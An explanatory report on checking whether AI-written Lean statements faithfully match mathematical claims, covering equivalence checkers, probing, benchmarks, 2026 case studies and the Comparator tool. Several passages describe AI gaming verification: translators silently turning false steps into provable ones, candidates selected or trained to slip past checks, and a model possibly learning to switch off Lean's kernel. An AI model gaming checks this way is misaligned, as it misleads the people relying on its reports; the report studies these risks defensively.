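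The restrictions also let some wrong pairs through. In an example from Li and colleagues, the reference is a real theorem of topology, which states that if two closed sets in a metric space have no point in common, each lies inside an open set and the two open sets don't overlap. The AI's version concludes only that closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which repeats the hypothesis. BEq+ accepted the pair. Its proof of the reference named the AI's version without depending on it, since Lean completed the step containing the name without using that version, and a library theorem then proved the reference.

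*AIProver* describes a related failure. If automation can prove the reference unaided, anything implies it, so BEq+ accepts a mere special case as equivalent.

Li and colleagues propose judging the finished proof term instead of restricting how a prover finds it. Their relation, SemantEq, permits four kinds of step: logical rearrangement, rewriting with an equation or "if and only if" theorem from the library, changing variables, and discarding information. Two statements count as equivalent if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other. One program searches for these chains, reruns each successful step without the other statement, and rejects the proof if the step still works. A second program audits proofs written by a language model.

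On 1,303 pairs, the search program recognised 65.6 percent of the equivalent ones and accepted none of the non-equivalent ones. BEq+ recognised 61.8 percent of the equivalent pairs. On a related test set, the search program recognised at most three more pairs when given nearly nine times the computing time. With GPT-5.6 Sol writing the proofs, the audit program accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 non-equivalent ones, even those for which Sol had found proofs in both directions.

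That last result is weaker than it looks. All 104 pairs were originally labelled "equivalent". Li and colleagues changed most of the labels after a review, and they reviewed 88 pairs because their own programs had failed to accept them. People made every final decision, but they would have been less likely to review a pair that the programs had wrongly accepted. Judged by the original labels, the search program still accepted no wrong pair, but it accepted only 51.4 percent of the equivalent ones.

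### Probing what a statement implies

Without a reference statement to compare against, a program can test a formal statement's consequences. For the extreme value theorem, an AI might predict that a correct version implies that the function has an upper bound, but doesn't imply that every function has a highest value. A prover then tests whether the Lean statement matches these predictions. The last row of the earlier table comes from this method. To generate good tests, Mohammad and Sheikh damage the English theorem in a particular way, such as removing a hypothesis or swapping quantifiers, and ask a model for statements that follow from one version but not the other. Different kinds of damage require different tests.

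At a false alarm rate of 3.0 percent, the best version caught 89.6 percent of damaged statements and the AI judge caught 63.3 percent. On the 384 AI translations, the best version agreed with the experts almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.81).

The paper's definition of faithfulness requires only provable equivalence, so a trivial theorem can count as faithful to a deep one, as in the earlier example of the swapped extreme value theorem. The definition allows several acceptable formal versions of the same English sentence, but that doesn't help if they are all theorems.

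Probing has the same weakness. If the candidate F is a theorem, then "F implies P" is provable exactly when P is a theorem, and "P implies F" is always provable. Neither result depends on what F means, so with a perfect prover every probe would give the same result for all theorems, including the swapped extreme value theorem and the real one.

Any difference between two theorems must therefore come from proofs that the prover fails to find within its 30-second limit. This may work quite well in practice, because a weak prover can derive an upper bound from the real theorem in a line or two but may fail to derive it from a trivial one. The results suggest that much of the method's success depends on such failures. Since 59 percent of the damaged statements had proofs, and the method caught 89.6 percent of all damaged statements, it must have caught at least 82 percent of the provable ones.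 A stronger prover could lower that figure.

The published procedure makes the result harder to explain. It records a fault when the prover refutes an implication that should hold or proves one that shouldn't. As printed, it doesn't record a fault when the prover merely fails to prove an expected consequence, although that failure would expose the swapped theorem. The paper's definition of the score may count such failures, but it doesn't clearly match the procedure.

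One of the paper's case studies also contains a mistake. The English theorem is that a group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if it sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The Lean version replaced groups with monoids, whose elements needn't have inverses, and this made the statement false. For example, the map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh report that every probe gave the expected answer, and they treat the change as a difference of convention that provability can't reveal. But a prover could have refuted the statement with this example.

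In ShadowBench, a related benchmark, experts review the probes, which helps catch badly chosen ones. As Li and colleagues describe it, a candidate must imply each of several "shadow" statements, and the shadows together must imply the candidate. But if the candidate and the shadows are all theorems, a strong enough prover can still prove each of these implications without using its premise.

### Translations that correct a false claim

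Translation systems can also err by turning a false claim into a true formal statement. This matters to people who use Lean to check an AI's informal reasoning step by step, because a translator that fixes a mistake without flagging it makes flawed reasoning look sound.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) divides unfaithful translations into three kinds. *Error induction* turns a valid step into a false formal statement. *Silent correction* turns an invalid step into a true one. *Semantic drift* gets the truth or falsity right but changes the meaning. A system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1 would show only semantic drift.

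A prover can detect the first two kinds without a reference. Cornish and colleagues took reasoning steps that people had marked as valid and altered them so that most became invalid. Their benchmark has 12,784 steps and altered counterparts. A translation system converts both versions into Lean, and a prover tries to prove or refute each translation. A translation is unfaithful if the prover refutes it when the original step was valid, or proves it when the step was invalid. Cases the prover can't settle don't count against the system. A weak prover can therefore miss failures but can't produce false ones, although an altered step that happened to remain valid would cause a false alarm.

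One valid step involved a number x with 3^x = 5. Kimina, one of the specialised systems, correctly made x a real number. When the researchers invalidated the step by changing a 45 to 51, Kimina made x a natural number instead. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the hypothesis was impossible and the false conclusion became provable.

All four specialised systems in the test silently corrected many invalid steps, and those best at translating valid steps made such corrections most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made them much less often. Cornish and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy. A system trained mostly on true theorems, or rewarded by its developers for provable output, could learn to produce provable statements regardless of the source's content, without any aim to please or mislead.

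The method can't detect semantic drift. If a true English theorem is translated into a Lean statement that is true but trivial, the translation passes because both statements are true. This fault is the most likely to mislead someone who reads only proved statements.

### A limit from computability theory

In a paper mainly about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Bastounis and colleagues prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. They imagine a textbook that lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in some variables n, x₁, …, x_k. The textbook's author picks one polynomial p and defines N as the least n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

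The algebra is trivial, but the remark assumes that N exists. N doesn't exist for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n. A natural Lean translation uses `sInf`, which returns 0 when no suitable number exists, so r gets the value 1 and Lean accepts the identity. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation and argue that a faithful translator should refuse the text.

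A translator that always refuses correctly must decide, for every polynomial on the list, whether N exists. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that, for any given program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. Deciding whether some n leaves the equation without a solution then means deciding whether the program runs forever on some input. That is harder than the halting problem, which concerns a single program and input. The theorem is that, with at least nine variables besides n, no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial, even with an oracle for the halting problem.

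Definitions that alternate more often between "for every" and "there exists" lead to even harder questions. Logicians rank such questions in the arithmetical hierarchy, where each level contains strictly harder questions than the one below. Bastounis and colleagues construct a version of the textbook example for every level from the second up. A translator that handled all these versions would have to solve problems beyond any fixed level.

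The theorem rules out a program that gives the right answer for every text of this kind. It still allows a program that sometimes answers "I can't tell", or one that settles a particular text. Similarly, no algorithm can decide which statements are provable, but provers still prove many of them. The ambiguity in x₁ + x₂ − n can be settled with a single line of reasoning, and other ambiguities are easier. The notation |x| can mean the absolute value of a number or the size of a set, and *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) describes a system that chooses between them by recording whether the text has treated x as a number or a set.

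The theorem also depends on what counts as a faithful translation. A translator could write "if N is the least number with this property, then the identity holds", which is true whether or not N exists, or list "N exists" as a separate claim that needs a proof. Either way, the translator wouldn't have to decide whether N exists, and a reader could see the assumption. Bastounis and colleagues could object that the first version weakens the text, whose author takes N's existence for granted. The second version keeps the claim that N exists and leaves open whether anyone can prove it.

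### When a system selects what passes

The detection rates above are for faults that arose by accident or that researchers introduced by a fixed rule. A system that can keep trying until a statement passes may get faulty statements past the same checks much more often.

Suppose a check misses 10 percent of wrong statements, and an AI submits ten wrong candidates. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With 22 wrong candidates, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

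Independence is a convenient assumption, and the real risk could be lower or higher than it implies. Suppose a check always misses one kind of fault, which makes up a tenth of accidental errors, and always catches the others, so its measured miss rate is 10 percent. A system that made one accidental error and repeated it on every attempt would have only a 10 percent chance of ever getting a faulty statement through, but one that learned to produce the kind of fault the check misses would succeed every time.

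Real checks miss some kinds of error more often than others. Mohammad and Sheikh's method misses 6 percent of swapped quantifiers but 34 percent of wrong types. With ten independent attempts, at least one wrong statement would pass 46 percent of the time for swapped quantifiers and 98 percent for wrong types.

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a check's low error rate on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to its error rate on mistakes chosen to fool it. BEq+ wrongly accepted 10 of 934 ordinary non-equivalent pairs, or about 1 percent. They then constructed 50 non-equivalent pairs to exploit the known weaknesses of such checks, for example by adding an easily proved claim to a real theorem or pairing a theorem with an unrelated fact. BEq+ accepted 44 of these, or 88 percent. No AI had searched for these pairs, and Li and colleagues point out that the set doesn't estimate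 how often such pairs occur in practice.

Li and colleagues' own search program accepted none of the 50 pairs, but the same team designed both the program and the pairs. Someone trying to fool SemantEq would look for different weaknesses, and the team identifies a possible one. Some library theorems used for rewriting have conditions. If the library can prove those conditions, such a theorem could in principle link any two statements that the library proves equivalent.

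Training can lead an AI system to find a check's weak spots even if the system doesn't intend to fool the check. *AIProver* uses BEq+ to help compute a reward, and gives half credit when a prover can derive the system's statement from the reference statement or the reverse, but not both. This lets the system learn from statements that are nearly right. Without a further safeguard, it would also give half credit to any statement that automation can prove outright, because every reference statement implies such a statement.

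Automatic checks can also help by selecting among candidate translations. Mohammad and Sheikh had a translation system produce several candidates, kept the one that scored highest on their probes, and sometimes asked for a revision. The share of unfaithful outputs fell from 19.4 percent to 10.3 percent with four candidates and to 8.7 percent with eight. If none of the candidates is faithful, though, the procedure returns the wrong statement that scores best.

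Faithful candidates are rarest in the hardest mathematics. In the previous section's invented example of open problems, a prover succeeded on 8 faithful statements and 40 that were too weak. A check that caught 90 percent of the weak statements and wrongly rejected 3 percent of the faithful ones would leave about 8 faithful statements and 4 weak ones, so about a third of the "solutions" that passed both the prover and the check would still be wrong. This assumes that the check catches weak statements with valid proofs as often as it catches faults in general, but equivalence tests and probes have the most trouble telling those statements from faithful ones.

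## What happened when AI systems proved mathematics that people judged by its statement

In 2026 mathematicians began accepting AI-written proofs that nobody had read, relying on the statement and a proof checker's result. How well this worked depended largely on who had written the statement. In one case, an AI wrote the statement of a lemma and another AI proved it. In another, the statement had been in Mathlib long before anyone had a proof.

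### A lemma that was easier than it looked

PrimeNumberTheorem+ is a collaborative project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results in Lean. In January 2026 it needed a certain inequality. GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, translated the inequality into Lean from the project's ordinary mathematical text, and AlphaProof proved it very quickly. Then a contributor noticed that the Lean version was wrong. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, explained that Lean had read n^(3/2) as n^1, because the statement divided natural numbers in several places where it should have divided real ones. A one-line theorem reproduces the effect:

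```
example (x : ℝ) : x ^ (3 / 2) = x := by norm_num
```

Lean treats the 3 and 2 in `x ^ (3 / 2)` as natural numbers because the expression doesn't specify that the exponent is real, so it rounds the quotient down to 1. When x is 10,000, the result is 10,000 instead of a million. Writing the exponent as `(3 / 2 : ℝ)` fixes this.

Tao thought the mistake was probably his. He hadn't reviewed Copilot's statement carefully enough, because it passed Lean's type check and "looked" right. He approved a change that corrected the statement and removed AlphaProof's proof, then opened a new task for the inequality the project needed.

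A person proving the lemma by hand might have wondered why it was so easy, but Tao pointed out that an AI tool may not. He also argued that the error would have come to light anyway once someone tried to use the lemma. On this view, such errors get corrected as the project goes on, as long as people have stated its final theorems correctly.

Whether later use exposes an error in a lemma's statement depends on whether the error makes the lemma weaker or stronger than intended. Suppose the project needed f(n) ≥ n^(3/2) but proved only f(n) ≥ n. A later proof that needs the larger bound will fail, and whoever is writing it will look for the cause. If the later proof needs only f(n) ≥ n, it will succeed and the final theorem will be correct, but anyone who quotes the lemma from its English description will be quoting something unproved. If the project instead needed f(n) ≤ n^(3/2) and proved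 f(n) ≤ n, the proved bound implies the intended one, so the error does no harm.

The later steps must also have the intended meaning. If an AI wrote those too, it could repeat `n ^ (3 / 2)` in each of them, and they would all be consistent with one another. The mistake would then show up only at a final theorem that somebody had worded correctly, so catching it depends mostly on Tao's proviso.

When someone publishes a theorem as a result in its own right, no later step in a proof uses it. Readers who want this kind of test have to do it themselves, by using the theorem to derive something they already understand.

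### Theorems that nothing else uses

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, the code for about 38 of the 290 results that came with it doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Lean therefore didn't confirm the main theorem in those cases, though readers could naturally assume it had.

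One of the papers claims to prove, without restrictions, Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive but is not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations. The Lean theorem may be clear, but a reader who finds it next to a paper with a bigger claim could still be misled. Comparing the two statements is enough to correct the mistake, but someone has to do this for each paper.

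The comparison can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote, and most of the sporadic groups aren't in Mathlib yet. When Buzzard wrote his post, he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proved it.

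This argument has some force, even though it sounds circular. The theorem, in its usual form, is that every finite simple group is on the list. Suppose an AI had mistyped the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, so that it defined a different group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. Because the list depends on many delicate definitions, a proof rules out many such errors at once.

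A proof of the theorem doesn't rule out an entry that covers too much. If the definition of one family accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true. A reader can test for this by asking for further proofs about individual definitions, such as a proof that the entry for the Monster describes a single group with the known number of elements, about 8 × 10^53. Later lemmas served the same purpose in Tao's project.

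The same Xena post gives an example of an error that trying to prove the statement does reveal. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post's Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, including 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will compile, although the statement itself does.

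### Erdős problems and their literal readings

People usually write the formal statements of Erdős problems, and the error is often in the source, as with the missing upper limit in problem 728. In problem 124 the error was in the Lean text, but Aristotle's proof still held after the correction.

At the start of 2026, Asher (2026) wrote in the Lean community's chat, in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, that Google DeepMind's AI agent Aletheia had solved problem 1051. Kevin Barreto then formalized the result in Lean. A second DeepMind preprint reported on Aletheia's attempts at many other problems on the Erdős website. This time people graded the solutions and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.

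According to the preprint, Lean wouldn't have replaced these graders because many of the problems are open-ended or easy to misread, so an expert still has to decide whether a formally verified proof answers the intended question. Joseph Myers, a member of the Lean community, replied that formalization could have separated the 63 from the 137, though it couldn't have shown whether the 63 had proved anything interesting. Barreto said he had pushed for formalization, but the idea was turned down because of the effort of verifying that the statements were correct.

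That effort might have been smaller if a system had formalized everything first, because the experts could have read only the statements that got a proof. But those statements are also the most likely to be too easy, since a prover succeeds more often on weak versions of hard problems. Some of the 137 flawed solutions could have become valid proofs of the wrong theorem.

Ralf Stephan, another participant, complained of "Erdös slop" as well as AI slop. He thought that in many cases nobody can get an unambiguous statement from Erdős's writing alone. Erdős died in 1996, so the mathematicians who maintain the problems have to settle what he meant. A proof of the literal version can prompt them to do so, and they then correct the English problem as well as the Lean one.

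### An existence theorem and its announcement

A company can also choose which version of a famous problem to prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven "Millennium Prize" problems. One concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Solving this problem requires a proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

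On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of existence, which it described as part of the prize problem. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company kept the 1,147-page argument private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders therefore could not compare the announcement with the theorem.

The physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, then argued that the announcement had been extremely misleading. One can prove that something exists by building a sequence of approximations and using a compactness argument to show that some of them approach a limit, but this may reveal very little about the limit. The official description of the prize problem excludes such "weak existence" unless other techniques establish further properties,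 such as the mass gap. According to the post, OpenAI proved existence in this weak sense and established nothing comparable to those further properties.

This is the view of one angry critic, and the physicists who reviewed the work were more favorable. The two sides may not disagree about the Lean theorem. It can be correct and valuable while the phrase "part of" the prize problem leads people to expect more than the theorem proves. The critic could make the objection precise only because the prize problem has an official text that specifies which kinds of existence count.

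### Navier–Stokes: one theorem and two proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Another of the prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it doesn't, because a solution can "blow up" in finite time. The company published a paper and a set of Lean files, which it described as formalizations of the paper's results. Many readers would take that description to mean that Lean had checked the paper's argument.

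Bastounis and colleagues compared the written proof with the Lean proof and found that they don't match. They begin with a much simpler example of such a mismatch, in which someone claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 and tries to prove it by factoring the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the faulty argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, so Lean accepted the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong.

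One of the mismatches in OpenAI's paper concerns Lemma 8.6, which takes a smooth periodic function F of two variables and undoes a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the result using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5 derivatives.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs split F into waves. Undoing the derivative can magnify a wave of frequency k by up to a constant times 1 + |k|. With four extra derivatives, the contributions still shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is enough to make their sum finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a series whose terms shrink with the fourth power, so it needs a fifth derivative. Its lemma is weaker because it assumes more about F to reach the same conclusion. OpenAI's Lean code can use five derivatives throughout and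 still reach its final theorem because a smooth function has derivatives of every order.

The second mismatch is in an estimate that helps prove two solutions must be equal. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies, so it is hard to say which bound is better. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the time interval, while the paper's holds at "almost every" moment. The arguments for the two bounds also differ.

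Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, and told it they were concerned that a translation was unfaithful. A prompt like that encourages the model to report a discrepancy. But they also traced both examples through the paper and the code themselves, and anyone can see there that the exponents differ. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI replied in the same article that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Two distinct proofs would be consistent with everything the study found.

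How much the mismatch matters depends on what a reader wanted from Lean:

| What might differ from the paper | What a reader would lose | Navier–Stokes files |
|---|---|---|
| The final theorem | Assurance that the problem is solved | Hansen thinks it is right |
| An intermediate result | Assurance about that result as printed | At least two differ |
| The argument | Assurance that the written proof works | Differs in at least two places |

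Someone who only wants to know whether a flow can blow up needs the first row. A mathematician who plans to use Lemma 8.6 in other work needs the second, and shouldn't assume that Lean has verified the version with four derivatives. Tao's self-correction doesn't help, because later steps in the Lean proof use Lean's version of the lemma and so never test the printed one.

OpenAI's explanation also leaves open whether the written proof contains an error. Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which an AI uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean proof until the checker accepts it. If the written proof has a gap, the AI is rewarded for working around it. We would therefore expect the two proofs to differ whether or not the written proof is sound.

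### The Riemann Hypothesis in one line of Mathlib

When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, neither he nor Claude had to word the theorem. As Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* points out, the definition was already in Mathlib. With a line break added, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
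  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The definition means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean counts natural numbers from 0, so the definition has `n + 1` where a textbook might have n. The `1 / 2` is safe, unlike the exponent in Tao's lemma, because `s.re` is a real number, so Lean uses real division.

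The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because the zeta function has no value at 1. Mathlib has to assign it one and uses about −0.98 by convention. Since that isn't zero, the condition doesn't change what the statement claims, but it saves readers from looking the value up. Without the condition about −2, −4 and −6, the statement would be false.

The remaining term, `riemannZeta`, has a technical construction in Mathlib, but a reader can trust the function without following it. Mathlib proves that `riemannZeta s` equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … whenever the real part of s is above 1, and that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, and that function is Riemann's.

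### Accepting 17 million lines unread

The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It goes through four questions that Buzzard had proposed on his blog nine days earlier: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

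For the first, the communities relied on the experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted Mathlib's definition. For the third, they wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the hypothesis in that file. Dozens of people reported that the code compiled, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent.

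Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks on the first day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists results that guard against quite different faults:

| Check | Result | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Broken or missing code |
| List the axioms behind the main theorems | Only Lean's standard three | An assumption added as an axiom |
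| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte | A doctored definition of the hypothesis |
| Replay every module in Lean's kernel | None rejected | Code that bypasses the kernel |
| Run two independent checkers on the whole proof | Both accepted it | A bug in Lean's kernel |
| Compare the main theorems with trusted statements | All matched | A different theorem under the right name |

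The third row matters as much as the last because a change to the copy of Mathlib that came with the proof could have altered the theorem's meaning without altering its wording.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models that found the proof. The results came from ordinary programs, which many people with no connection to Sutherland also ran. Using Claude would have been a serious weakness if the results had depended on its judgment.

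The log refers to five main theorems. One is the Riemann Hypothesis, and the others extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function but multiply the terms of its series by a repeating pattern of coefficients. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, explains that the theorems cover every such pattern but don't automatically extend to broader classes of functions. A headline that mentions only the "generalized Riemann Hypothesis" could lead readers to think they do, since mathematicians use similar names for conjectures about much larger families.

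The joint statement confirms only the wording of the original hypothesis. For the other theorems, matching a trusted file is only as reliable as someone's reading of that file. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, links to a page that prints all five theorems in Lean and explains why each means what it should. The wording needs care because some L-functions have extra zeros with real part 0, so copying the zeta version would give a false statement. A proof rules out that mistake, since a false statement can't be proved, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem too weak.

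Sutherland also tried something close to the test that Tao expected later lemmas to provide. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he checked whether the proof could be used to prove other statements that are mathematically equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The value of this is easiest to see in an equivalent that Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and H for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann Hypothesis holds exactly when

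σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × log H

for every positive whole number n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A reader who distrusted everything in Mathlib about complex numbers could still read this inequality, and a Lean proof of it would settle the matter. Equivalence between two theorems usually means little, because any two theorems are equivalent. Here the reader gains something else, namely a proof of a second statement in entirely different terms. A flaw in the definition of `riemannZeta` wouldn't affect its meaning.

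### A shorter proof and the prize

The false belief that spread most widely after the announcement came from Alpöge's four-page English note, which mentioned a proof of more than 250,000 pages. Mint (2026) reported the figure as fact. Alpöge later said it was a joke, which he had tried to signal through the pedantic wording of the main theorem, and apologized for the confusion. He also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", as Business Standard reports. Neither admission affects the theorem, since nobody had accepted it on the basis of the note or the quality of the code.

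On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a compact version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Its five theorem statements are identical to the old ones, so nobody had to work out their meaning again. Rubinstein reports that it had passed all checks by the next day, including a comparison of the statements and a five-hour run through six kernels.

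Understanding the argument is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide to the proof for the zeta function, a working draft he wrote with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages on 22 November. It still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions without fully proving any of them. Someone who read only the guide might conclude that the proof was incomplete, when only the guide's explanation of it was unfinished.

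The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quoted its president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". He called the announcement historic and expected the proof to take time to understand. The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. A checker's verdict on the statement can contribute to that acceptance. The institute still has to decide what the prize is meant to reward, so its hesitation isn't a sign that it doubts the theorem.

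### The cases that nobody has noticed

People found every gap described here by comparing a formal statement with a project's notes, a paper, or an official problem description. Any gaps they missed aren't on the list, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often AI-proved theorems mislead their readers. The famous cases are especially unreliable for this purpose because thousands of people had a reason to look at them.

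OpenAI's October release would be a better place to measure this. It has about 252 results, excluding the 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. In November Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically run his tests on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. Experts could draw 60 of the 252 results at random and read only the statements and definitions. If 11 of the 252 were misleading, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

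None of the people who found these gaps reported evidence that an AI had worded a statement to deceive. Copilot's lemma looks like an ordinary slip, and AlphaProof proved what the project gave it. The missing theorems in OpenAI's release seem to be the result of hurried publication. Similarly, Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

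The Riemann Hypothesis adds little to this evidence, because Claude had no influence over the wording of Mathlib's definition and so could not have misled anyone through it. A system can mislead readers when it writes new definitions for its own theorem, as in the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups, and these are also the statements that the fewest people have read.

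## Procedures that limit what the AI may choose

Mathlib contains a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis but not of most results, so people using an untrusted AI usually have to limit its choices in other ways. They can write the statement themselves, forbid new definitions, test the definitions they allow, or have someone else formalize the same request.

### Fixing the statement first

Comparator works with two files. The person with the question writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The AI supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. A short settings file lists the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms. According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, it then takes these steps:

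1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, where code can read the computer's files but can write almost nowhere except the project's build folder.
2. It runs a separate program that exports the compiled challenge as a plain list of definitions, theorems and proofs.
3. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It collects every definition that the challenge's theorem depends on, directly or through other definitions, and checks that the solution contains identical ones.
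5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda too if the user asks for that.

The export guards against an unusual attack in which a doctored compiled Lean file takes over a program that loads it. This is possible because a compiled Lean file consists largely of memory addresses, which Lean follows without checking. Böving explained in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), a Lean community chat thread, that such a file could at worst take over the exporter, which can only pass data to comparator.

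The fourth step stops the AI from changing what it was asked to prove. Suppose the challenge contains `odd_square` with the correct definition of `IsOdd`, and the AI changes `2 * k + 1` to `k`. The theorem's text stays the same, but comparator rejects the solution because the definitions differ. Comparator checks the statements symbol by symbol, so the AI cannot choose their wording. This can be a nuisance, because it also rejects equivalent rewordings, such as `n ^ 2` for `n * n`.

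These guarantees require users to trust everything the challenge file imports, including any downloaded copy of Mathlib. They also require that users not compile the solution themselves before running comparator, because code in the solution could rewrite the challenge file, and comparator would then correctly confirm a solution to the altered challenge.

The check is quick for a single result. Böving timed it at 20 seconds on one processor core for one Erdős proof. That is too slow for training, because expensive processors sit idle while a program checks each batch of proofs. Developers therefore want faster, less thorough checks, but Rute saw a danger in doing without a trustworthy one. If a model's proofs pass Lean's outer layers but fail in the kernel, the model might learn to switch the kernel off, possibly without anyone noticing.

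Comparator also allows challenges with a blank definition for the solver to fill in. It checks the name and type of the solver's definition, along with the axioms, but not whether the content is any good. If the definition is supposed to be a number above 37, the solver can enter 38. If it is supposed to state whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the solver can enter the hypothesis itself, which is the circular kind of answer described earlier. According to the documentation, every such solution therefore needs a further check, possibly by a person. The same applies when someone writes a main theorem and leaves the AI to define its terms.

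### Where challenge files come from

Rute expected that many challenge files would contain mistakes and that many proofs would never have had a challenge file at all. He wanted a program that could reduce thousands of lines of AI-written Lean to a small file with just the theorem and its definitions. Böving thought this was a trap, because the check assumes that the challenge file is trustworthy. A small file would save a person a lot of reading, but if nobody reads it, comparator's approval means only that the AI proved a statement it wrote itself.

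Two months later, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) proposed preparing challenge files for many open problems in advance, using only Mathlib. Elliot Glazer imagined a website with a single text box, where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and get either congratulations or the first error. Boris Alexeev considered misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat, and wanted the community's guidelines to mention it.

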